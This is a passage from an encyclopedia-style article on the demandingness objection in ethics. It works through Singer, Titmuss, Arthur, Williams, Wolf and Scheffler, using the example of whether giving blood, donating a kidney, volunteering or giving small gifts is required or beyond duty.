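# Small Acts of Help and the Duty to Do the Most Good: The Demandingness Debate over Blood, Kidneys, Small Gifts and Volunteering

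## The question and the terms it needs

The demandingness debate is a dispute in moral philosophy about how much people must give up to help others. It mainly concerns theories that require everyone always to do whatever helps most. Critics object that such theories leave people too little of their own lives, and defenders answer that other people's needs are urgent enough to justify the demand. The modern argument began in the early 1970s, mostly over large sacrifices such as giving away most of one's income. The same theories also apply to modest acts like giving blood or serving at a soup kitchen, where they raise difficulties beyond how much people must give up.

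Suppose Ruth has a free Saturday morning. She is healthy and not short of money. She could walk to the church hall and give a unit of blood. She could work an extra paid hour and donate the wage to a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. Or she could stay at home and read the newspaper.

An act consequentialist thinks Ruth must do whichever of the three has the best results, counting everyone's good equally. If her wage would do more good than her blood, she must go to work. It would then be wrong to stay at home and, less obviously, to give blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives two similar cases. For an act consequentialist, spending an evening watching television is wrong if volunteering at the food bank would do more good, and volunteering at the food bank is wrong if delivering medical aid in Africa would do even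 more.

Most people, however, would think it kind of Ruth to give blood and send the money, and they would not think worse of her for reading the paper. Hardly anyone would say she did wrong by choosing the church hall over the extra hour.

A charity analyst estimates what donations achieve and might not use the word "wrong" at all. Analysts compare what one more unit of blood does for patients with what donating one more hour's wage does for children at risk of malaria. They could rank the wage far ahead and still have no opinion on whether Ruth may stay at home. Many of them belong to effective altruism, the project and movement of using time and money to help others as much as possible. Some effective altruists do draw conclusions about duty, but those conclusions need a moral premise as well as the ranking.

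### Results, rules and foresight

Consequentialism is the family of theories on which right and wrong depend only on how good the results are. Consequentialists disagree about what counts as good. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill thought it was happiness. Others, as the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) explains, prefer satisfied desires, or a longer list that might include friendship and art. Consequentialists also disagree about what to assess. Act consequentialists assess each act separately and require the best one available. Rule consequentialists ask which rules would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them, and tell people to follow those rules. Ruth's trouble comes from act consequentialism, which is also the usual target of the demandingness objection.

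Nobody can know on Saturday whether Ruth's blood will save a woman in labour or go out of date in a refrigerator. Most consequentialists therefore judge an act by the results a person could reasonably expect. They also separate the standard that makes an act right from the method a person should use in deciding. Ruth need not spend the morning calculating, since that takes time in which she helps no one, and she will often do better by following sensible habits. This relieves some of the strain on her, but giving blood was still the wrong act if the wage would have done more good and she could have known it.

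### Duty and what lies beyond it

A duty is something it is wrong not to do. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond duty. The term comes from the Latin for paying out more than one owes. Medieval Catholic theologians built a doctrine on it, which held that everyone had to keep the commandments, while poverty and chastity were recommended to those who sought perfection. Luther and Calvin rejected the doctrine because they believed no one can do even what duty requires, let alone more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), philosophers outside theology took up the subject properly only in 1958, when J. O. Urmson published "Saints and Heroes".

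Urmson objected that moral theories classified every act as required, permitted or wrong. He described a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. The soldier had no duty to do it, and nobody could blame the others for holding back. But calling his act merely permitted puts it in the same class as tying his shoelaces. Urmson concluded that there must be a further class of acts that are good to do but not wrong to omit.

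Philosophers disagree about whether small kindnesses count as supererogatory. Urmson allowed that a person can go just beyond duty by being a little more generous than fairness demands. *Exploring and Expanding Supererogatory Acts* (White, Samuel and Thomas, 2022) summarises David Heyd's conditions, which small acts can also meet. The act must be neither obligatory nor forbidden; leaving it out must not be wrong or deserve criticism; it must be good both in its intended results and in itself; and the agent must do it voluntarily for someone else's sake. On the ordinary view of Ruth's Saturday, giving blood easily meets these conditions.

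The philosopher Claire Benn defines supererogation more strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on supererogation, she counts an act as supererogatory only if it is better than some permissible alternative and at least as good as every permissible alternative that requires no greater sacrifice from the agent. If an extra hour at work would do more good than giving blood and require no greater sacrifice from Ruth, giving blood seems to fail this test. It may still pass, because Benn measures "better" relative to a particular beneficiary, and Ruth's extra hour at work is no better for the patient who receives the blood. So even among philosophers who believe in acts beyond duty, whether a modest local act counts as one can depend on whether the alternatives must help the same person.

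Act consequentialists have no room for the category in any version. For them, the best available act is a duty and anything less is wrong. (Where two acts tie for best, the agent may choose, but neither is better than the other.) One can also deny the category without being a consequentialist or requiring the best act every time. Pybus, in *'Saints and Heroes'* (1982), argues that anyone who calls the soldier good is committed to holding that people ought to be like him. She does not mean that everyone should leap on grenades. People ought to have his courage and use it in their own circumstances, and an agoraphobe who does an elderly neighbour's shopping may show just as much of it. Pybus would find fault with Ruth if she never put herself out for anyone. But her argument doesn't make the extra shift compulsory and the blood session wrong, because the duty she describes is to be a certain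 sort of person.

What Kant called an imperfect duty falls between strict duty and pure generosity. It requires people to help but lets them choose whom, when and how. Ruth must take the good of others as one of her aims, but she may pursue it through blood this month and through money the next, or skip a Saturday. The duty is still binding, and a person who never helped anybody would violate it. This latitude seems to suit modest acts, but latitude over how much to help also seems to let people refuse even when helping would require no sacrifice. Some defenders of imperfect duties reply that anyone who refuses in such a case has not really adopted the aim.

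That reply comes close to a more specific principle, the duty of easy rescue, under which you must help someone when you can benefit them greatly with little sacrifice. Whether this duty covers donating blood depends on how large the benefit is.

### One more unit

Analysts who measure the benefit of donations distinguish between average and marginal value, which everyday talk about charity tends to blur. The average value of a set of donations is their total benefit divided by their number. The marginal value is the difference that one more donation makes. Suppose twenty volunteers at a soup kitchen serve two hundred meals, an average of ten each. If the kitchen's only stove is already at full capacity, a twenty-first volunteer adds no meals, even though the average is ten. On a morning when only two people turn up, a third may add far more than ten. Ruth is deciding only whether to give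 her own hour or her own unit, so marginal value is what matters to her.

Money is similar. An extra $10,000 a year changes the life of someone earning $20,000 much more than that of someone earning $100,000. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics uses this example to explain why each further unit of a good tends to be worth less to the person who gets it. This is the main reason to expect Ruth's wage to do more good in a poor country than at home.

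To compare a transfusion with a bed net, analysts also need a common unit. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. Ten more years at half of full health count as five QALYs, as do five more years in full health. The unit works fairly well for deaths and illnesses, but it is much less useful for measuring the company a volunteer gives a lonely man.

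### The objection in numbered form

The Seven Pillars Institute's *Demandingness Objection* sets out the argument in the form that the philosopher Tim Mulgan gave it in 2001. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Consequentialism makes demand D.
2. D is an unreasonable demand.
3. So consequentialism makes unreasonable demands.

These lines do not include the claim that the theory is false. Tanyi, in *The Case for Authority*, supplies the missing steps: if a moral theory makes unacceptable demands, we have reason to reject it, so we have reason to reject consequentialism. The argument is still widely used, and Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, calls it a "textbook objection".

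Consequentialists can resist the argument at line 1 by denying that their theory requires so much. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that people know far more about the needs of those around them than about the needs of distant strangers, and so usually do the most good close to home. If he were right, modest local help would often be the best act. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, finds this reply hopeless today, because good aid agencies will do more with the money than well-off people can by spending it in their own circles. He is surely right about money, but a donor cannot send a unit of blood to wherever need is greatest, so its value has to be estimated separately.

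The other reply grants that the demands are heavy but denies that this counts against the theory. Its defenders say that the outrage behind line 2 comes from self-interest or from a failure to imagine how other people live. Case's *Rethinking Demandingness* quotes Liam Murphy's remark that such demands strike "just about everyone as absurd", which shows how strong that outrage is.

The objection can be raised against non-consequentialists too. *Defusing the Demandingness Objection* (2013) states it for any moral view: if a view demands too much, it is mistaken. W. D. Ross, who believed in separate duties not to lie, kill or break promises, held that people must produce as much good as they can whenever no such duty conflicts with doing so. Ruth has no conflicting duty on Saturday morning, so Ross's view would also require her to go to work.

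How plausible line 2 is depends on what D stands for. If D is "Ruth must give up this one hour", line 2 looks false, because an hour is not much. The standard way to get from small demands to large ones is to repeat them. In an example from Tanyi's *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, you have a pound and can either buy chocolate or help an unusually effective charity spare a child a crippling illness. You ought to give the pound. But the same reasoning applies to the next pound and the one after it, and you end up very poor. If D is "Ruth must give every hour and every pound until giving more would hurt her as much as it helped others", line 2 is hard to deny.

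A third candidate is "Ruth must not give blood, because the wage would do more good." Many people would find that unreasonable too, but not for the reason given in the objection. The extra shift may be no greater a sacrifice for Ruth than giving blood, and in that case she cannot object that too much is being asked of her.

### Three questions people run together

The case of Ruth's blood therefore contains more than one dispute:

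- Must I do as much good as I can?
- If I do less, may I choose a modest local act over a better one?
- Does a large duty to strangers cancel small duties to people nearby?

Most of the literature on demandingness is about how much people must do. Some writers argue that people need not do all the good they can. They defend a permission to do less than the best, which is the moral freedom to choose an act that does less good than another available one. They usually justify this permission by the sacrifice that doing more would require of the agent, and that justification works well enough for Ruth's newspaper.

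A permission to do nothing does not by itself justify Ruth's choice to give blood rather than earn the wage. Some philosophers accept a conditional duty to help most: if you choose to help, you must choose the way that does the most good for the same sacrifice, even if you were free not to help. If that duty is combined with a generous permission to do nothing, Ruth may read the paper or work the extra hour, but she may not give blood. Objecting to the size of the sacrifice neither avoids this result nor settles whether it is absurd or correct.

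The question about people nearby concerns duties we already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands describes someone who passes a drowning child while hurrying to make a donation that will save two lives and cannot wait. If saving the child were just another way of doing good, the traveller ought to keep going. Many people think that would be wrong, which suggests that rescue is a distinct and stronger duty. Family ties raise the issue in a less dramatic way. Mulgan's example is a prosperous mother who already gives a good deal to charity. She can afford either music lessons for her children or a further donation to an aid agency, and she chooses the lessons, knowing that the donation would do far more good.

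Ruth's blood donation fits neither pattern, because the patient who gets the blood is neither drowning in front of her nor her child. If she owes that patient anything special, it must be because they share a town or a health service, which is a weaker connection than either of those.

### Four acts

Four kinds of help come up again and again in these disputes, and they differ in ways that affect all three questions.

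| Act | Cost to the helper | Risk | Can the helper repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small gift, such as a few pounds in a local tin | A little money | None | As long as the money lasts |
| An hour of volunteering | Time, and whatever else the hour could have earned | Usually negligible | Weekly or more |
| A unit of blood | About an hour and some discomfort | Bruising or faintness; serious harm is rare | Every two to four months |
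| A kidney | Major surgery and weeks of recovery | A small risk of death, and some added risk of kidney failure later | Never |

In Heyd's classification, a small gift counts as beneficence, which is giving one's goods, and an hour of one's time counts as volunteering, which is giving one's services. Blood and kidneys fit neither category well, since a body part is not quite a possession or a service. Of the four acts, only giving a kidney fits the traditional complaint about sacrifice. *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* uses it as the standard example, in which the objector thinks a kidney is so much to ask of a man called Joe that he may keep it. The purest case is the non-directed donor, a living person who gives an organ to a stranger chosen by the transplant system.

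Repetition complicates the ranking. Donating a kidney is a heavy demand, but a person can do it only once. The body also limits how often anyone can give blood, so a duty to give it whenever possible would take up only a few mornings a year. Small gifts and volunteer hours have no such limit, so although each is a very small sacrifice, a person can always be asked for another.

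## Blood, famine and the first objections, 1970 to 1982

In 1970 Richard Titmuss, professor of social policy at the London School of Economics, published *The Gift Relationship*, a comparison of how Britain and the United States obtained blood for transfusion. British donors were unpaid, while American blood banks relied on a mixture of cash payments, credit schemes and voluntary donations. Titmuss thought the British system was safer and cheaper and made for a better society. The economists and philosophers who argued with him over the next few years were mostly not asking how much morality can demand, but they included Peter Singer, a young Australian philosopher who had just published the best-known argument that it demands a great deal.

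### Titmuss on the unpaid gift

In *The Gift of Blood*, an essay for American readers, Titmuss (1971) listed the features that set blood apart from other gifts. Donors almost never know the patient, so they can expect no thanks. Nobody punishes or shames people who don't donate. Donors want nothing back and hope never to need a transfusion. The donor's body soon replaces the blood, but it may save the patient's life. If there is a duty of easy rescue, it seems likely to include giving blood.

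In practice few Americans gave blood in this spirit. Counting the plasma that drug companies bought, Titmuss estimated that American blood banks collected about eight million units a year in the mid-1960s. Roughly half came from people who sold their blood, and only 7 per cent from people who gave to strangers without payment, debt or pressure. In New York City such gifts fell from 20 per cent of donations in 1956 to about 1 per cent in 1966.

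People who sold their blood were often poor, and many were prisoners. Their blood was more likely to carry hepatitis, which no laboratory could then detect, so patients depended on donors to be honest about their health. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health followed 68 heart-surgery patients and found that hepatitis developed in 53 per cent of those who received almost entirely commercial blood and in none of those who received almost entirely volunteers' blood. The study was small, and some of the paid blood came from another part of the country, so geography could explain part of the gap. But researchers in several other cities had also traced most of the infections to paid donors.

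Titmuss feared infection, but he also feared that a country that got used to selling blood would go on to sell hearts, kidneys and eyes. His daughter, writing for openDemocracy, recalls that he considered the chance to give as much a right as having somewhere to live. *Who is my stranger?* (2022), a reissued chapter of his book, compares unwillingness to give without immediate reward to a refusal of friendship in the gift-exchanging societies that the anthropologist Marcel Mauss studied.

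### Arrow's reply and Singer's defence

The economist Kenneth Arrow replied to Titmuss in 1972, the year he shared the Nobel Prize. He admired the book but could not see how a market would take away anyone's chance to give. If a blood bank pays some donors, others can still give for free, so the market only adds a choice. He did not rule out that payment might discourage giving, but according to AcaWiki's summary of *Gifts and exchanges*, he treated that as an empirical question and thought Titmuss had not produced the evidence. He also explained the hepatitis more simply, arguing that paid donors, unlike unpaid ones, have a reason to lie about being ill.

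Arrow also did not want society to use up "the scarce resources of altruistic motivation" on jobs that prices could do. He wanted to save them for cases where markets fail. Cato and Lutz (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow, moral obligations, and public policies*, show that he thought moral obligations very important in those cases.

Singer (1973), in *Altruism and Commerce*, defended Titmuss. He conceded that Titmuss had been wrong to describe the issue as a clash between a freedom to give and a freedom to sell. Singer thought the real claim was about attitudes, namely that an unpaid system encourages people to help strangers and a market alongside it discourages them. In England and Wales, where donors were unpaid, donations rose by 277 per cent between 1948 and 1968 and kept up with demand. In the United States and Japan, where blood was for sale, unpaid giving had collapsed and hospitals ran short.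 Singer admitted that this evidence was inconclusive, since the countries differed in many other ways, but he held that it shifted the burden of proof to the doubters. That seems generous to Titmuss.

Singer put more weight on what donors told Titmuss. Nearly 80 per cent of about 3,800 answers about why people first gave blood expressed a sense of responsibility for others. A machine operator wrote that you can't get blood from supermarkets, and that sick people can't get out of bed to ask for it. A farmer's wife wanted to repay the unknown person whose blood had helped her through two operations, and she brought her children along as they became old enough. Singer thought the machine operator would have been less likely to come forward if blood had been on sale.

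He also denied that altruism is scarce in the way oil is. He compared it to sexual potency, which renews itself with use and weakens without it. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which psychologists placed a woman beside a broken-down car. More drivers stopped to help her if they had just passed a man changing a tyre for someone else.

A leading advocate of demanding duties thought a modest gift of blood did good beyond helping the patient. It kept up a habit of generosity in the giver and in people who noticed, and it kept one necessity of life from being bought and sold. A consequentialist can accept all of this, because a stronger habit of giving is a good result. An analyst who counted only the patients treated would undervalue a blood donation.

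It is less clear how much of that value Ruth can claim for her own Saturday. The habit depends on the whole system of unpaid giving, which will survive if she stays at home. In *Selling Yourself*, the philosopher Archard (2002) sympathetically restates the loss that worried Titmuss and Singer as a loss of "imagined community", and it is hard to see how one absent donor could cause it. Singer's paper defends a policy. He did not compare a unit of blood with a gift to famine relief or claim that anyone had a duty to give blood.

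### "Famine, Affluence, and Morality"

Singer had published his argument about famine in the same journal a year earlier. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, has the full essay on its page *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, with a postscript he added a few years later. He wrote the essay in November 1971, when a cyclone, a civil war and long-standing poverty had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Britain had given less than £15 million, and had already spent £275 million on developing Concorde.

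His argument has few steps:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they have too little food, no shelter or no medical care.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. Well-off people can prevent such suffering and death by giving to famine relief, and much of what they would give up is trivial by comparison.
4. So they ought to give, and it is wrong of them not to.

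Step 2 is the strong principle. Singer also offered a moderate principle, which he thought nobody could reasonably deny: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Both principles require only that people prevent harm. Singer left open that making others as happy as possible might be good without being a duty. In a world without serious preventable suffering, nobody would have a duty under his argument. In 1971 he thought it required people to work full time to relieve suffering, allowing for rest.

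To illustrate, Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy, because that is trivial compared with a death. Almost everyone agrees, and Singer wanted to show how much that judgment commits them to.

The principle takes no account of distance. A neighbour's child ten yards away and a Bengali ten thousand miles away have the same claim to our help, if we can help them equally well. Singer allowed that people may once have had reason to favour their own town because they knew what it needed, as Sidgwick had argued. But he thought relief organisations with observers on the spot had removed most of that advantage. In a much later essay, *Outsiders*, Singer remarked that as far as he knew nobody had disputed that distance in itself makes no moral difference. His critics argued instead that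 we have special ties to family, friends and fellow citizens.

Singer also argued that a person's duty to help doesn't depend on how many others could help. If other people stand round the pond doing nothing, the child still needs rescuing. He considered the argument that, because £5 from everyone would be enough for Bengal, nobody need give more than £5. The premise may be true, but the conclusion follows only if everyone else actually gives £5, and they won't. If they did, the refugees would need less, and the duty would change accordingly.

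Singer's conclusion removes the usual line between duty and charity for this sort of giving. He holds that sending money to Bengal instead of buying new clothes is a duty, not generous or supererogatory, and that failing to send it is wrong. The ordinary view treats helping as an imperfect duty at most. *World Hunger* points out that on that view people can do everything charity requires without helping anyone who is starving, because there are always pressing needs close to home, so a local literacy class or an hour at the soup kitchen would be enough. Singer would ask whether the hour could have prevented something worse elsewhere.

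### Where giving stops

The strong principle requires you to keep giving until another gift would cause you or your dependents as much suffering as it would relieve. Singer called this the level of marginal utility. He acknowledged that it meant living in nearly the same material circumstances as a Bengali refugee, but he still thought the strong principle was correct. Peard (2003), in *World hunger and the moral requirements of self-sacrifice*, defends him even on this point.

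The moderate principle requires less, since you may refuse to give more once you would lose something morally significant, and becoming destitute surely counts. Singer did not say exactly where the limit falls. He thought the principle would still require people to give away so much that the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear.

The limit is hard to find when small sacrifices are repeated, like the pounds in Tanyi's example. *Study Guide*, an introduction to Singer's essay on a website about utilitarianism, raises the same difficulty with seconds of life given up one at a time. It proposes judging the sacrifices together, so that if a series would add up to something significant, the moderate principle does not require the whole series. It compares the needs of the world's poor to an endless line of ponds with drowning children, where it may not be wrong to take a break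 sometimes, even though a child will drown.

### Blood and kidneys on each principle

Singer wrote about money, but his principles apply to anything that prevents harm. Giving a unit of blood takes Ruth an hour and leaves her with a sore arm. If a patient needs it and would otherwise go without, both principles require her to give it. She can give only a few times a year, so the total sacrifice stays small.

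The duty to give blood depends on how much blood is needed. Titmuss reported that the British blood service had never been aware of a shortage of potential donors, and Singer repeated this in 1973 as evidence that unpaid giving worked. If it was true, one more British donor prevented hardly any harm, so neither principle gave that person much of a duty to donate. The duty was stronger for an American in a city short of blood.

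Suppose patients do need Ruth's blood, and she can either give it or earn an hour's wage for famine relief. Under the strong principle, she must earn the wage if it would prevent much more suffering, because she would sacrifice only the smaller good her blood would do. If the two goods are roughly equal, she may do either.

The moderate principle gives a different answer because it never requires anyone to sacrifice something morally significant. Helping a patient who needs blood is significant on any account, so the principle cannot require Ruth to give up the blood session for the wage, even if the wage would do ten times as much good. But she would give up nothing important by doing either instead of spending the morning reading the newspaper, so she must do one of them. Singer did not draw this conclusion, and as a utilitarian he would probably not have welcomed it. It reverses the conditional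 duty to help most, because Ruth may choose the less effective kind of help but may not stay at home.

The two principles differ more clearly on kidney donation. The surgery and its risks are a real loss to the donor but not comparable to someone else's death, so the strong principle requires donation whenever a transplant is likely to work and the donor could not do more good in some other way. The moderate principle does not require it, because major surgery is a morally significant sacrifice.

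### Arthur on kidneys, eyes and entitlements

The American philosopher John Arthur applied the strong principle to body parts in "Rights and the Duty to Bring Aid" (1977). Losing a kidney may shorten your life, he wrote, and losing an eye may make it less enjoyable, but neither loss compares with dying of kidney failure or being totally blind. The principle therefore obliges you to give up a kidney and an eye. Arthur concluded that the principle was wrong because it ignores that your body is yours.

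Arthur generalised the point by appealing to entitlements, which include rights and desert. A farmer who has worked all summer has a claim to the harvest that a neighbour who spent the summer fishing lacks, even if the neighbour is now hungrier. Arthur thought that we all have rights against interference, but that a stranger has a right to our help only if we have promised it or taken on some special role. Great need can override entitlements, but in Arthur's view a principle that compares only losses and gains leaves entitlements out.

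In later versions of the argument, Arthur also asked what moral code it would be reasonable for a society to adopt. The code would have to work for real people, who care more about themselves and their families than about strangers. If it required too much, they would ignore it, or obey it and have less reason to work. Arthur thought a workable code would require people to help strangers only when they could do so without a significant loss of happiness for themselves or their families. Even so, people would have to give up many luxuries, and they would clearly have to give blood.

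*Suffer the Little Children* suggests that most people who resist Singer share Arthur's concern that helping the starving asks too much of them. Arthur hardly disagrees with Singer about modest acts, though. His examples are an eye, a kidney and the fruits of a year's work. His argument bears on Ruth's choice between the blood and the wage through the idea of ownership. If the hour belongs to her, then once she has met her limited duty she may spend the rest of her time as she likes, whether on reading the newspaper or on help that does less good than it might.

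Singer could reply in several ways, most simply that his principle concerns what people ought to give and does not authorise anyone to take it. He counted doing something wrong in itself as a sacrifice of moral importance, so the strong principle would not support a surgeon who stole a kidney. Your right to your kidney lets you decide what happens to it, but you can still decide badly. The real disagreement is over Arthur's belief that entitlements also give the owner a moral reason to keep things. Singer denied this in Giving What We Can's version of the postscript, arguing that moral judgments must be impartial and that we may not give our own interests extra weight just because they are ours. He quoted Thomas Aquinas, who held that the rich owe whatever they have in superabundance to the poor by natural right. A healthy person's second kidney is arguably closer to superabundance than most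 savings are.

Singer could also accept the conclusion about kidneys but dispute the facts. In the 1970s the body often rejected a kidney from an unrelated donor, so the expected benefit was much smaller than Arthur's comparison implied. Surgeons could graft a cornea, which can come from a dead donor, but they could not make a transplanted eye see. The reply about kidneys grew weaker as anti-rejection drugs improved, and Singer later wrote admiringly about people who gave a kidney to a stranger.

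Singer had already replied to the argument about a workable code in 1972. Sidgwick and Urmson had warned that people might abandon morality altogether if it was too demanding. Singer thought this unlikely, and said the warning applied only to what we should demand of others. It might be unwise to blame Ruth for not giving half her income even if she ought to give it. He added that what people will do depends on what those around them expect. Where giving 5 per cent makes a rich man look generous, a proposal to give half will sound absurd. He defended the same view of altruism against Arrow in the debate over blood. Arthur's argument is strong if people's generosity is fairly fixed, but weaker if it grows with use.

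Singer conceded one point to Arthur, who had argued that the moderate principle implies little or no duty because people can regard almost anything they enjoy as morally significant. Singer agreed that someone could sincerely think fashionable clothes significant without being obviously irrational, and he concluded that the moderate principle was too weak. He maintained that it still had force for people who admit they spend money on things that don't matter by their own standards.

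### A cousin's bone marrow

In 1978 Robert McFall, who lived in Pittsburgh, asked an American court to compel his cousin David Shimp to give him bone marrow. McFall had aplastic anaemia, a disease in which the marrow stops making enough blood cells. A first test suggested that Shimp might be a suitable donor, but he refused to go any further. Surgeons would have drawn the marrow through needles from Shimp's pelvic bone while he was under anaesthetic, and his body would have replaced it within weeks.

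Judge John Flaherty refused the order in *McFall v. Shimp*. He wrote that the common law imposes no legal duty to rescue another person, and that forcing Shimp to undergo the procedure would violate the sanctity of the individual. He also called Shimp's refusal "morally indefensible". McFall died about two weeks later.

Flaherty saw no conflict between these judgments. The law may protect a person's choice because otherwise courts could force people into surgery, and that reason holds however badly the person has chosen. So much of the horror at giving up an eye in Arthur's example may be horror at someone else taking it, and a legal right to refuse is enough to answer that. Showing that a person may refuse without doing wrong requires a further argument about how much the donor would give up.

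Shimp's case resembles giving blood, since the body replaces what it gives, and giving a kidney, since it involves an anaesthetic and some risk. Under the strong principle, his refusal was clearly wrong. Under the moderate principle, it might be permissible if a few days of pain and a small medical risk are morally significant, but many people would then agree with Singer that the principle is too weak. But Flaherty's moral verdict doesn't easily apply to Ruth. McFall was an identified person and a relative, and Shimp was the only likely match anyone had found. If Ruth doesn't give blood, another donor can usually supply the patient.

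### Williams and integrity

Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, made a different objection in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). He described George, an unemployed chemist with young children. An older colleague can get George a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George strongly opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal, so a utilitarian will tell George to take it.

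Williams thought this was the wrong answer, but he objected mainly to how utilitarians reach it. They hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. So other people's plans help to determine what George must do, and his own deepest convictions count as just one more item in the total. Williams said that people build their lives around commitments to a cause, a person, a career or an institution, and that it is absurd to expect them to set these aside whenever the calculation goes against them. He argued that this demand attacks people's integrity, by which he meant the connection between their actions and the convictions they live by. He did not think that the utilitarian answer was always wrong. In his other case, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen of twenty villagers from a firing squad by shooting the other one himself, and Williams thought that Jim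 should probably shoot.

This objection does protect some local helpers. A woman who has run the same soup kitchen for twenty years, and would not recognise her life without it, has the kind of commitment Williams had in mind. Telling her to close the kitchen and take a better-paid job to fund malaria charities would be an attack on her integrity. The farmer's wife in Titmuss's survey, who brought each of her children to the blood session in turn, may be another example. But the objection protects people according to how deeply they identify with what they do, so it would protect a mountaineer or a collector of rare books just as well. Most donors do not build their lives around giving blood, and Ruth could give up her session and still feel like the same person, so the objection does not defend her. It would be stronger if she were asked to give up every Saturday, and the career she loved,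 to do whatever helped most.

Williams later wrote that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who stops to consider whether morality permits him to prefer his wife, has "one thought too many". In *Outsiders*, Singer applies the phrase to someone who visits a sick friend in hospital after working out that the visit is an efficient use of an afternoon. Singer agrees that we should go out of friendship, but he follows the philosopher R. M. Hare in separating everyday thinking from occasional reflection on whether our habits are good ones. On reflection, he thinks friendship is justified because few people can live well without it, and gratitude because it encourages cooperation, but loyalty to one's race is not. He allows only as much partiality as friendship and gratitude require, which leaves room for hospital visits. The same reasoning would give some support to a donor who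 gives blood out of gratitude for an earlier transfusion, although she is repaying one stranger by giving to another.

### Wolf's moral saints

In "Moral Saints" (1982), the American philosopher Susan Wolf asked whether it would be good to be as morally good as possible. She described two kinds of saint. The Loving Saint is happy only in making others happy, while the Rational Saint cares about the same things as everyone else but gives them up out of duty. Wolf was glad that neither she nor the people she loved most were saints of either kind. Someone who spends every free hour feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve a backhand. A saint would also have to avoid cruel jokes, and would probably be rather dull. Wolf argued that we admire athletes, musicians and wits for qualities that are not moral, and that we want our children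 to have some of them.

Wolf held that people can also judge a life from what she called the point of view of individual perfection, and that moral reasons do not always outweigh reasons of that kind. On this view, someone can admit that she would be morally better if she sold the oboe, and keep it without feeling that she has to justify herself in moral terms. Wolf did not conclude that moral theories should demand less, so a defender of the strong principle can accept nearly everything she says about saints and still insist that keeping the oboe is wrong. He has to deny, however, that it could be reasonable to do wrong for the sake of a richer life.

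In Wolf's contrast between the moral saint and the person with other interests, small local acts belong to the saint. Her saints are patient, hospitable and charitable in daily life, and working in a soup kitchen takes time they could spend playing the oboe. She could hardly object to giving blood for an hour every few months, which leaves almost as much time for everything else. Her essay gives Ruth a reason to keep some Saturdays for herself, but no reason to prefer giving blood at the church hall to working an extra shift to pay for bed nets, since both are ways of being good.

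## Permissions, fair shares and rules, 1982 to 2000

Williams and Wolf both thought people should be able to keep something back for themselves, but neither worked out how much. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler tried to do so in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He kept the consequentialist's impartial ranking of outcomes and agreed that people may always bring about the best one, but he denied that they are always required to. He proposed an agent-centred prerogative, which permits each person to give her own interests more weight than they have from an impartial point of view.

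Scheffler rejected a simpler arrangement in which people would have to do their best for the world half the time and could do anything in the other half. Ruth would owe every second Saturday and could spend the others as she pleased. He thought this would split her into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and the egoist would be free even to hurt people. He wanted a freedom that applied throughout a person's life and gave way when too much was at stake for others.

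### What the prerogative allows

Scheffler's 1982 formula is hard to follow. Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, complained that, read literally, it compares a difference between two quantities with a proportion. Kagan offered a clearer version, and Scheffler's own restatement in 1992 is much the same. It uses a number, M, for how many times more heavily a person may count her own losses than other people's. Ruth may do a less good act P if, for every better act O open to her:

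good lost to others by doing P instead of O ≤ M × extra sacrifice that O requires of her

Suppose M is 30, and give Ruth's three options some invented values.

| Act | Good to others | Cost to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Give blood | 5 | 2 |
| Work and donate the wage | 50 | 2 |

If Ruth stays at home instead of working, others lose 50. Working would leave her 2 worse off than staying at home, and 30 times 2 is 60. Since 50 is less than 60, she may stay at home rather than work. She may also stay at home rather than give blood, because others lose only 5 and the limit is again 60. So she may stay at home and read the newspaper.

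If Ruth gives blood instead of working, others lose 45. Working would require no more sacrifice from her than giving blood, so the sacrifice she avoids is 0, and multiplying it by 30, or by any larger M, still gives 0. The prerogative therefore forbids her to give blood, even though it allows her not to help anyone. The prerogative exists to excuse people from sacrifices, and Ruth avoids none by choosing the church hall over the extra shift.

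Giving blood passes if Ruth would lose 2 units more by working than by giving blood, because the limit is then 60, and 45 falls below it. The extra loss could arise in two ways, which differ on whether she may stay at home and read the newspaper. If the shift is simply more tiring, so that she loses 4 by working, she may do any of the three. But suppose she would be sorry to miss the blood session, as the farmer's wife in Titmuss's survey surely would have been. She misses it by staying at home too, so she now loses 2 by staying at home, 2 by giving blood and 4 by working. Giving blood passes against working, but staying at home fails against giving blood, because others would lose 5 and Ruth would save herself nothing. An attachment worth 2 units therefore makes it wrong for her to stay at home with the newspaper. If the attachment is worth between 1.5 and about 1.8 units, she may do any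 of the three.

So the prerogative can protect a modest local act, but only for someone who would mind giving it up. It does not protect a donor who comes when the service writes to her but would be just as happy doing something else.

Some philosophers think M should not be constant. Mulgan (1997), in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, raised a new objection to Scheffler's version and replaced it with a prerogative in which the weight of a cost is not proportional to its size. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands, you might be allowed to count your own loss five times over to avoid a headache, and twenty or thirty times to avoid losing your legs. This suits Arthur's case of the kidney but counts against Ruth's newspaper, because an hour's work is closer to the headache. With M at 5, the limit is 10 and the loss to others is 50, so she must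 go to work.

### Kagan's demand for a reason

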